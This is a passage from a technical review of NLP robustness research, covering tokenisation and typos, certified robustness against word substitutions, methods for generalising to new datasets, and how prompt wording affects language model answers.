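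CANINE was also trained differently from the other models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of tokenisation. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training 14 language models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in their tokeniser. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, with variations that native speakers wrote or checked. The table shows how much accuracy five of the models lost on the variations, as a share of their accuracy on the unchanged questions. "Noise" covers typos, scanning errors, look-alike characters and odd spacing.

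| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

ByT5, which splits text into bytes, is substantially more robust than standard subword tokenisers to English spelling and grammar errors. Altıntaş and colleagues make this claim more generally, but across all categories ByT5 tied with three subword tokenisers, including Comma. Using bytes also makes texts much longer, so a model is slower and more expensive to run.

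The most robust tokeniser, TokenMonster, uses subwords, though its model had lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it is robust because, unlike many tokenisers, it splits a word the same way regardless of capital letters or a preceding space. Consistent splitting may therefore matter more than the size of the pieces, but real tokenisers differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that conclusively.

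*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary subword tokeniser but builds each token's embedding from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings get similar embeddings. In a small model with 124 million parameters, typos changed the predicted next token less often than with standard embeddings, though the test had only 110 pairs of prompts.

### Proving that no swap can succeed

A defence that survives one attack may fail against a better one, as the HotFlip results show. Certified robustness avoids this by proving, for a particular text, that no edit in a stated set can change the model's prediction.

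A classifier might give each word a score, add up the scores and label the text "positive" if the total is above zero. The table shows a three-word review with several allowed substitutes for each word.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lowest-scoring substitute | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Even if an attacker picks the worst substitute for every word, the total is still positive, so no combination of swaps can change the label. With five substitutes per word there are 216 versions of the review, and this one sum is enough to show that they all get the same label.

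Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. For each number in a word's embedding, the program finds the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes. It then works out a range for every unit in the next layer. If a unit computes $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and each input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible value is

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_j>0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j<0} w_j u_j$$

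and swapping l and u gives the highest. The program repeats this through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the text has a certificate.

Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for a normally trained convolutional network. They then trained one to minimise a weighted sum of the usual loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow, widening the ranges gradually. This network was provably right on every allowed version of 74.2% of reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy is between these two figures. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas attacking them took over three hours.

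On SNLI, where the attacker could change only the second sentence, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and that model's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. In the typo experiment by Huang and colleagues, the network trained with interval bounds lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy when every allowed typo was tested was nearly three times that of the adversarially trained network.

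### Why the bounds fail on deep networks

Each range is correct, but the method treats the ranges as independent. Suppose a number x can lie between 0.4 and 0.9, two units in the next layer copy it, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows one copy to be 0.4 while the other is 0.9, so it gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5.

The next layer starts from this inflated range and widens it further. If each layer doubled the width, the range would be 4,096 times too wide after the 12 layers of the standard BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT for this reason. A text may therefore be safe even if this method cannot certify it.

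### Certificates from random substitutions

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. One such method, SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), creates many random versions of a text by replacing every word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 related words, which can include the original word. The classifier labels each version, and the most common label is the system's answer.

The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the random versions come from the synonym's set instead, but most of the words in the two sets may be the same. Let $r_i$ be the smallest share of word i's set that any of its synonyms has in common with it. Swapping any or all of the words can then change the share of votes for a label by at most

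$$d = 1 - \prod_i r_i$$

Suppose a small change to the input can shift each label's score by at most d. In the worst case, the correct label's score falls by d and the next-highest score rises by d, so the answer stays correct if the correct label leads by more than 2d.

Suppose three words in a review have synonyms, and each has an overlap of 0.9. Then d is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, and the lead must exceed 54.2 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, since it gives a lead of 60 points. With ten such words, the required lead would be 130 points, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 100. The method therefore needs almost complete overlap for long reviews. The overlap is often that high, because words linked by a chain of synonyms share exactly the same set when the whole chain has no more than 100 words.

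Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. In their tests, ordinary BERT scored 91% on unedited reviews and 20.1% on reviews edited by TextFooler. Because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample, its certificate has a small chance, such as 1%, of being wrong.

The size of the sets strongly affects accuracy. For a convolutional network, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy, while sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. Sets of 1,000 included so many unrelated words that accuracy fell to 67.5% clean and 65.1% certified. The method did much worse on Amazon reviews, where its certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though interval bounds gave just 14.0%.

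Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different lists of synonyms. *Causal Intervention* uses a newer smoothing method and reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB, which is 7.2% above its closest competitor but well below SAFER's own 87.35%. *Causal Intervention* also found that SAFER's clean accuracy could drop from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

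### Edits outside the list

A certificate for synonym substitutions doesn't cover any other kind of edit. A review that is safe from every listed substitution may still be mislabeled after one typo, an added sentence or a paraphrase that reorders the words. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as open problems. The number of versions covered can make a certificate sound broader than it is, since 10³¹ versions of a review may all have the same sentence structure.

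The list can also contain mistakes. If it allows "girl" to replace "kid", the correct answer to an inference example may change, and a certificate on that example would then guarantee that the model still gives the old answer. Chen and colleagues found that SAFER's training can encourage this error.

Researchers can measure certified accuracy only on texts whose correct labels they already know. For a new text, a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong.

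### Do these methods work on large language models?

Training on noisy text seems to help models withstand noise. Tao and colleagues continued training several language models on text with random errors and measured how far noise in a tenth of the characters shifted the models' next-token probabilities. On a scale from 0 to about 0.69, the average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.17. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they adjusted only about 0.5% of the parameters. Its accuracy on short film reviews rose by 5% at a noise rate of 10% and by 19% at a rate of 30%, while its accuracy on clean reviews did not change.

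For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on AG News rose by 13% at the 30% noise rate. But its accuracy on clean text was only 68%, compared with 94% for the BERT model that TextFooler attacked. Tao and colleagues also used random noise and did not search for damaging edits. This matters because adversarial training looked excellent in Huang and colleagues' experiment until they checked every edit.

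Making a model larger only partly substitutes for such training. Altıntaş and colleagues used the same tokeniser to train models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean accuracy, respectively. The improvement was mostly in the noise category, which includes typos. Kumar and Mishra note that fixes for large language models often target one weakness and are hard to generalise.

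Certificates face greater obstacles. The largest model certified above is BERT, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and interval bounds had already failed on it. Smoothing could in principle work with a model of any size if the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. The model would have to answer each question many times, with most of the words replaced at random. A film review may still be recognisable after that, but a mathematics problem will not be, because "more" can become "less". When the model writes its answer freely, there is no fixed set of labels to count votes for.

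## Can a model be trained to carry over to new datasets?

To protect a model against typos or synonyms, researchers first decide which edits it should withstand. They can't list the changes in a dataset that doesn't exist yet, so every method in this section relies on a guess about how new data will differ from the training data. Each method tends to help only to the extent that its guess is right.

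### Broader pretraining

The least specific guess is that the new text will resemble something in the model's pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretrained models with older networks that started from word2vec, a set of word embeddings learned from general text. The older networks learned everything else from labelled reviews. The table shows accuracy on the unfamiliar set of film reviews. The target drop is how far this accuracy falls below that of the same kind of model trained on that set.

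| Model | IMDb → SST-2 | Target drop | SST-2 → IMDb | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (processes one word after another) | 63.7% | 23.8 | 78.0% | 11.9 |
| Convolutional network | 83.0% | 2.3 | 81.0% | 10.0 |
| BERT, standard version | 87.6% | 4.3 | 87.5% | 4.3 |
| BERT, large version | 88.6% | 5.0 | 88.3% | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 91.0% | 4.6 | 92.8% | 1.5 |

The pretrained models were the most accurate in both directions, and they usually lost less accuracy too. But the convolutional network trained on IMDb lost only 2.3 points, so the LSTM's large drop is not typical of older networks. The large version of BERT lost at least as much as the standard one, which suggests that size alone does not help.

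Hendrycks and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead to larger and more varied pretraining data, though their comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Size alone is not enough, since networks built on GloVe, another set of word embeddings, did worse than BERT even though GloVe came from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion. Even with pretraining, BERT did poorly at rating music reviews after training on reviews of baby clothes.

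### A few training examples that contradict the cue

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) offers a narrower explanation of why pretraining helps. After training on MNLI, a BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. Ordinary BERT scored 62.5% and the large RoBERTa 77.1%. MNLI contains 727 training pairs that contradict the shortcut, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a different matching rule.) The pretrained models may have learned more from those pairs.

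Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

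Counterexamples in the training data don't always enable a model to carry over to a new dataset. Quora's duplicate-question dataset includes 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, yet models trained on it scored only 36% to 43% on PAWS, a test made of such pairs. BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Models trained directly on examples from each test quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but only around 90% on PAWS after nearly 12,000 examples.

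Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving will stop too early.

### Training on several datasets at once

People who train a model on several datasets assume that a new dataset will share patterns with at least some of them. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI together with SNLI, Quora and PAWS, its HANS score rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa's did not improve. Adding three inference datasets to the Quora data raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa's from 42.6% to 51.7%.

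When the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, BERT's score on PAWS fell back to 38.2%. When they instead removed the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, it stayed at 44.3%. The extra datasets therefore seem to have helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from counterexamples already in the Quora data. This may be one reason why the systems in the MRQA competition, which trained on six question-answering datasets, still scored lower on unfamiliar ones.

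### Discounting a known cue

A researcher who knows which cue is misleading can be more direct. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed the same method at about the same time. They first train a weak model that has access only to the cue, such as how many words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They then train the main model on the full text, but compute its loss from a combined prediction:

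$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here p is the main model's probabilities for the labels, and b is the weak model's. The formula multiplies the two label by label, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At test time, the researchers use p alone.

Suppose the weak model gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is then the same as the weak model's. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is already small, so training changes the main model little. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is large, and the main model has to learn to use something else in the text that indicates neutral.

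In the earlier example with two cues, the weak model would supply the studio name's weight of 2.20, leaving the main model to learn the sentiment word's weight of 1.39. On its own, the main model would score 80% on both datasets, instead of 90% on the original and 50% on the new one. The drop on the original dataset is expected, because the main model no longer uses the studio name, which is a useful cue there.

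Clark and colleagues obtained these results with BERT trained on MNLI:

| Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Combined with the weak model | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Combined, with adjustable trust in the weak model | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| The same, with a penalty for ignoring the weak model | 66.2% | 84.0% |
| Less weight on examples the weak model gets right | 69.2% | 83.5% |

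The method in the last row, which uses no combined prediction, did best on HANS. But scores varied a lot from run to run, so the ranking of the methods means little.

He and colleagues report a far larger gain. They scored BERT on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, using F1, which is zero for a model that always answers "entailment". For the three shortcuts, F1 rose from 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 to 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. But they gave the new method eight passes through the data and ordinary BERT only four, and longer training improves HANS scores by itself. Discounting overlap is also probably not the whole explanation, because F1 for the first shortcut rose even further, to 79.8, with a weak model that had access only to the hypothesis and so couldn't measure overlap.

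The formula assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by planting a cue along with a second mark that showed when the cue was unreliable. When the mark was present, the main model learned to cancel out the weak model, and gave the cue's label a probability of 22.5% instead of about 33%. The version with adjustable trust avoids this, but the main model can then learn to ignore the weak model, so the researchers added a penalty. They had to choose the penalty's strength using the test set, so those results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

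With the penalty, their system's F1 on Jia and Liang's passages with a distracting sentence rose from 42.5 to 51.8, but on ordinary SQuAD it fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They had fitted the weak model to the way Jia and Liang wrote the distractors; with a more general weak model, F1 on these passages reached 48.3. The method therefore does best when the researcher already knows how the new data will differ. It also needs some examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, because, as He et al. point out, the main model learns nothing if the weak model is always right.

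### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\,]$$

P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. For MNLI, they made six groups by combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

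This method assumes that the new data will contain the same groups in different proportions. If so, the model's loss on the new data is guaranteed not to exceed its loss on the worst group, because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. The method gives no protection against a dataset with new vocabulary or a new kind of question.

At first, group training barely helped. BERT's accuracy on the worst group was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training. A large network can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group training almost nothing to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 77.7% with group training and 66.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was slightly lower with group training, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

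Each training example needs a group label. A program can check for negation words, but it can't label examples by a cue that nobody has noticed. The number of groups also grows quickly as cues are added. Ten cues that are each present or absent, combined with three classes, make 3,072 groups. That leaves about 67 MNLI examples per group on average, and many groups would be empty.

### Removing the easy examples

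Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite on several datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. The method does not require a list of cues. It assumes that if a simple classifier can predict an example's label, the example is probably easy for a bad reason.

The researchers train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. They then repeatedly split these examples at random, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's predictability is the share of its tests in which the classifier labels it correctly. They delete the most predictable examples and repeat the process until few predictable ones remain or the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

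Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS pairs where each shortcut fails.

| Training data | Words from the premise | Unbroken run of words | Complete clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

On HANS, a model trained on a well-chosen third of SNLI did better than one trained on all of it. On seven other categories of inference test, filtering the training data changed accuracy by less than three points, raising it in four and lowering it in three. The reported drop in accuracy on SNLI itself, from 92% to 62%, is mostly due to harder examples, because the second figure was measured on the examples left after filtering.

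The assumption is also questionable. A review that contains "amazing" is easy to classify for a good reason, but a filter based on predictability can't distinguish that word from the name of a film studio that happens to appear mostly in positive reviews.

### Adding pairs edited by hand

Researchers can also add examples that contradict the cues. Kaushik and colleagues did this with the edits their crowd workers made to change labels. Researchers hope that whatever the workers changed is what determines the label, so the model will learn to ignore everything they left alone.

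On inference, training on edited pairs helped with further edits of the same kind. With 8,300 training examples in total, BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise when the training data included edited pairs, and 44.6% when it didn't. But it did worse on ordinary SNLI pairs, scoring 73.5% with the edited data and 77.8% without. The benefit didn't carry over to other datasets either. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs were no more useful than the same amount of ordinary data, and that they could make a model less robust on difficult test examples.

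*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why such data can fail to help. For example, suppose a premise describes a woman's two children eating a pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a contradiction, leaving everything else the same, including "two". A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, because it can't distinguish a reliable feature that nobody edits from a spurious one. It will then accept "The three children are eating something" as following from the premise.

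Consider a simple linear model in which the spurious features are as informative as the reliable ones. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal, training on edited pairs gives a worse model than ordinary training when both are tested on data where the spurious features predict nothing.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained one RoBERTa model on 1,400 examples in which every edit inserted words and another on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples, then compared the two.

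| Type of edit in the test | Trained on insertions | Trained on ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Words replaced | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Numbers or quantities changed | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Negation changed | 55.0% | 69.3% |

When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. But adding more pairs edited by workers soon stopped helping, and with more than about 2,000 examples, training on ordinary data gave higher accuracy. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited pairs and 73.8% after training on ordinary ones. Because workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, the edits also strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

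If training on narrow edits is why models do poorly on new datasets, looser edits should help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports this for film reviews. It used a language model to rewrite the reviews more loosely than crowd workers had. Classifiers trained on these rewrites did better on most other sentiment datasets than classifiers trained on the workers' edits, but worse on tests made up of human edits.

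### Fine-tuning with explanations

More recently, in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), Shah, Cogill and colleagues fine-tuned the large language model Mistral-7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds, with or without a written explanation of each rating. They used six sets of conversations and tested each model on all of them.

In 27 of the 30 cases where the training and test sets differed, the model trained with explanations had the smaller error. The paper mentions only one exception, but its results contain three. The largest improvement was for a model trained on film dialogue and tested on questions about Amazon products, whose mean squared error fell from 0.0385 to 0.0162. Models trained on the Amazon questions had errors of 0.0129 without explanations and 0.0119 with them, so explanations removed most of the extra error from changing datasets.

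Part of the benefit probably comes from making it harder for the model to overfit the ratings, rather than from teaching it better reasons for them, because training with randomly chosen words from the real explanations also helped, though less. The test was also fairly easy. Language models had written all the ratings and explanations using the same procedure, so the labelling rules never changed between datasets.

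How developers fine-tune a model may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared three methods on Llama 3 models. In one instruction-following test, with a spurious cue in 90% of the training examples, average accuracy was 33% after training on model answers, 37% after training on comparisons between answers (DPO), and 40% after training on answers marked good or bad (KTO). The order varied between models, and the 8-billion-parameter model did best with DPO.

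### Fine-tuning or prompting?

A prompted model isn't trained on a task-specific dataset, so it can't pick up that dataset's cues. Prompting depends on the user being able to describe the task in words and on pretraining having covered similar text. In the comparisons by Awadalla and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues, described earlier, the best fine-tuned models were far more accurate than prompted models on familiar data. Prompted models lost less accuracy on new data, but this only brought them about level with the best fine-tuned models.

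The method of fine-tuning also affected robustness when training examples were few. The usual method adds a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Models that instead learned to write the answer out, as they would when prompted, kept more of their robustness. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that training models to write the answer preserves some of what they could do before fine-tuning.

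The two comparisons favour fine-tuning when someone has labelled examples of the text the system will handle. Fine-tuning can also teach a model conventions that are hard to put into a prompt, such as how long an answer should be. Prompting gave similar accuracy without the work of labelling when the kind of text wasn't known in advance. Both comparisons predate the much stronger models of 2026, so prompting probably compares even better with fine-tuning now.

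## Does the wording of a prompt still change what a language model answers?

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the text to classify, but a prompted model also receives an instruction. Whoever writes the prompt chooses its wording and layout and, for a multiple-choice question, the order and labels of the options. None of these choices should affect the answer. When they do, researchers call the problem prompt sensitivity. They measure it by keeping the question the same and changing the text around it.

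According to the overview *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), prompt sensitivity became widely visible with GPT-3, whose performance varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples. Later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but their output can still change with the phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

### Colons, capital letters and spacing

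Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting. A prompt in their tests consists of fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", each followed by some text. They varied the punctuation after the label, its capitalisation, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, such as "(A)" or "[A]". If $m(p_i)$ is a model's accuracy with format $p_i$, then

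$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the problem. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format.

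The spread compares the best format with the worst, so it can grow but not shrink as researchers try more formats. It is closer to a worst-case test than to a typical user's experience, and the 76-point spread is the largest among many combinations of model and task.

### Rankings that change with the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instruction itself. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand, and kept an average of 240 per task for LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. They tested up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each wording. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

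To measure how well the rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W. If m wordings each rank n models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model i's ranks, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the sums. Suppose two wordings rank three models. If both give the same order, W is 1. If the second swaps the top two models, W is 0.75, and if it reverses the whole order, W is 0. The actual values were 0.27 to 0.54 for the ten LMentry tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 for the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks.

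In one case, rewording the prompt moved the model T0pp from first place to ninth. This example exaggerates the problem, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked, from thousands of possible pairs, the two wordings whose rankings differed most. A score based on 100 examples also has a margin of error of up to ten points, so similar models will often swap places by chance. But the wording had a statistically significant effect on 21 of the 25 tasks, so chance does not explain all of the changes.

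The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect a model's accuracy. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an experiment in which reordering them lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2% to 3%. A model that tends to choose "A" when unsure will score lower if the correct answer moves from A to C. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a remedy that shuffles the options of a few questions, estimates how strongly the model favours each label, and corrects for that preference.

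### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to the options, such as the letters A to D, and count the most probable one as its answer. But some prompts may lead the model to begin with "The correct answer is", which makes all four letters improbable as the next token. The most probable of them may then not be the answer the model would have written. Programs that search the written reply for an exact string can also reject correct answers.

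Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, and also with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% with the usual scoring, a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (A deviation that small limits the range to under three points, so the 17-point range given in the paper must be a mistake.)

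The model rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates rank the models in the same order. With four models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a pair's correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
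| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the usual scoring already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, so the judge made almost no difference. On GPQA, the rankings changed a good deal even with the judge. The paper highlights a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but this figure includes the three closed models, and models that differ more in ability are easier to rank consistently.

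Because Hua and colleagues scored the same models in both ways, their comparison is strong evidence that the scoring method caused most of the variation in average accuracy. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on BIG-bench, so scoring may also have added to the variation they found. The comparison can't show how much it added, because the models in those studies were also older and may have been more sensitive to wording.

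### Stable averages, unstable answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues checked the judge by having people grade one model's answers to 50 questions. The table shows how often all 12 templates led to the same result, whether right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
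| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

More than a quarter of the questions got a right answer with some templates and a wrong one with others, and on GPQA nearly half did. Hua and colleagues still treat these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact. The test is strict because one deviation in 12 counts as a failure, but lenient because a question that the model always gets wrong counts as a success. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the models always output the most probable next token.

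The averages stay stable because the changes mostly cancel out. When the wording changes, the model misses some questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers some it had missed. Stable averages are good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but a person who asks a single question may still get a wrong answer because of how it was worded.

Sadrieh measured how much of the variation disappears in averages in this way. The global span is the gap between the best and worst template's average score. The local span is the gap between the best and worst score for each question, averaged over questions. Their ratio gives

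$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

Suppose a model is asked two questions and answers one correctly only with wording A and the other only with wording B. Both wordings score 50%, so the global span, the gap in overall accuracy between wordings, is zero. The local span, the gap on individual questions, is 1, so ρ is 100%. Across 11 datasets and four small models, ρ averaged 54%. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

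Sadrieh takes almost the opposite view on scoring to Hua and colleagues, arguing that comparing option probabilities hides sensitivity. A model can keep the correct option slightly ahead of the others while the answer it would write changes completely. Both views can be right, because option probabilities can make a model look unstable when its written answers are fine, or stable when they aren't. But Sadrieh's preferred score, Rouge-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it can also penalise a correct answer that uses different words.

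Average results can also change with the wording. *MemToC* (2026) tested how often a model keeps its own answer when a tool returns an incorrect one. Across three wordings of the question, each model's rate varied by 7 to 15 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked highest with one wording and lowest with another. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed correct tool results 9.3 points less often when the prompt omitted a sentence stating that the model could not call the tool again. That sentence did not mention the tool's reliability.

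A different answer to a reworded prompt is not always an error. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from the results of an experiment. Their lists were very stable when the same prompt was repeated, but differed between two similar prompts. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following their instructions.

### A mathematical account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why equivalent prompts lead to different answers. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the rest of the model as roughly linear between the two states:

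$$\log \pi(y\mid h_1) - \log \pi(y\mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the log probability changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\|g\|\,\|h_1-h_0\|$$

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states. If this bound were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give nearly the same probability.

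Liu and Chu computed the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between states grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too little to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread prompts with the same meaning apart instead of clustering them.

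The algebra is sound, but a large bound doesn't imply a large difference. If g is (3, 4) and the states differ by (4, −3), the bound is 25 and the estimated difference is zero. The approximation also holds only for small distances. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2. A distance of 70 means they did not rescale the language model's states this way, so some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

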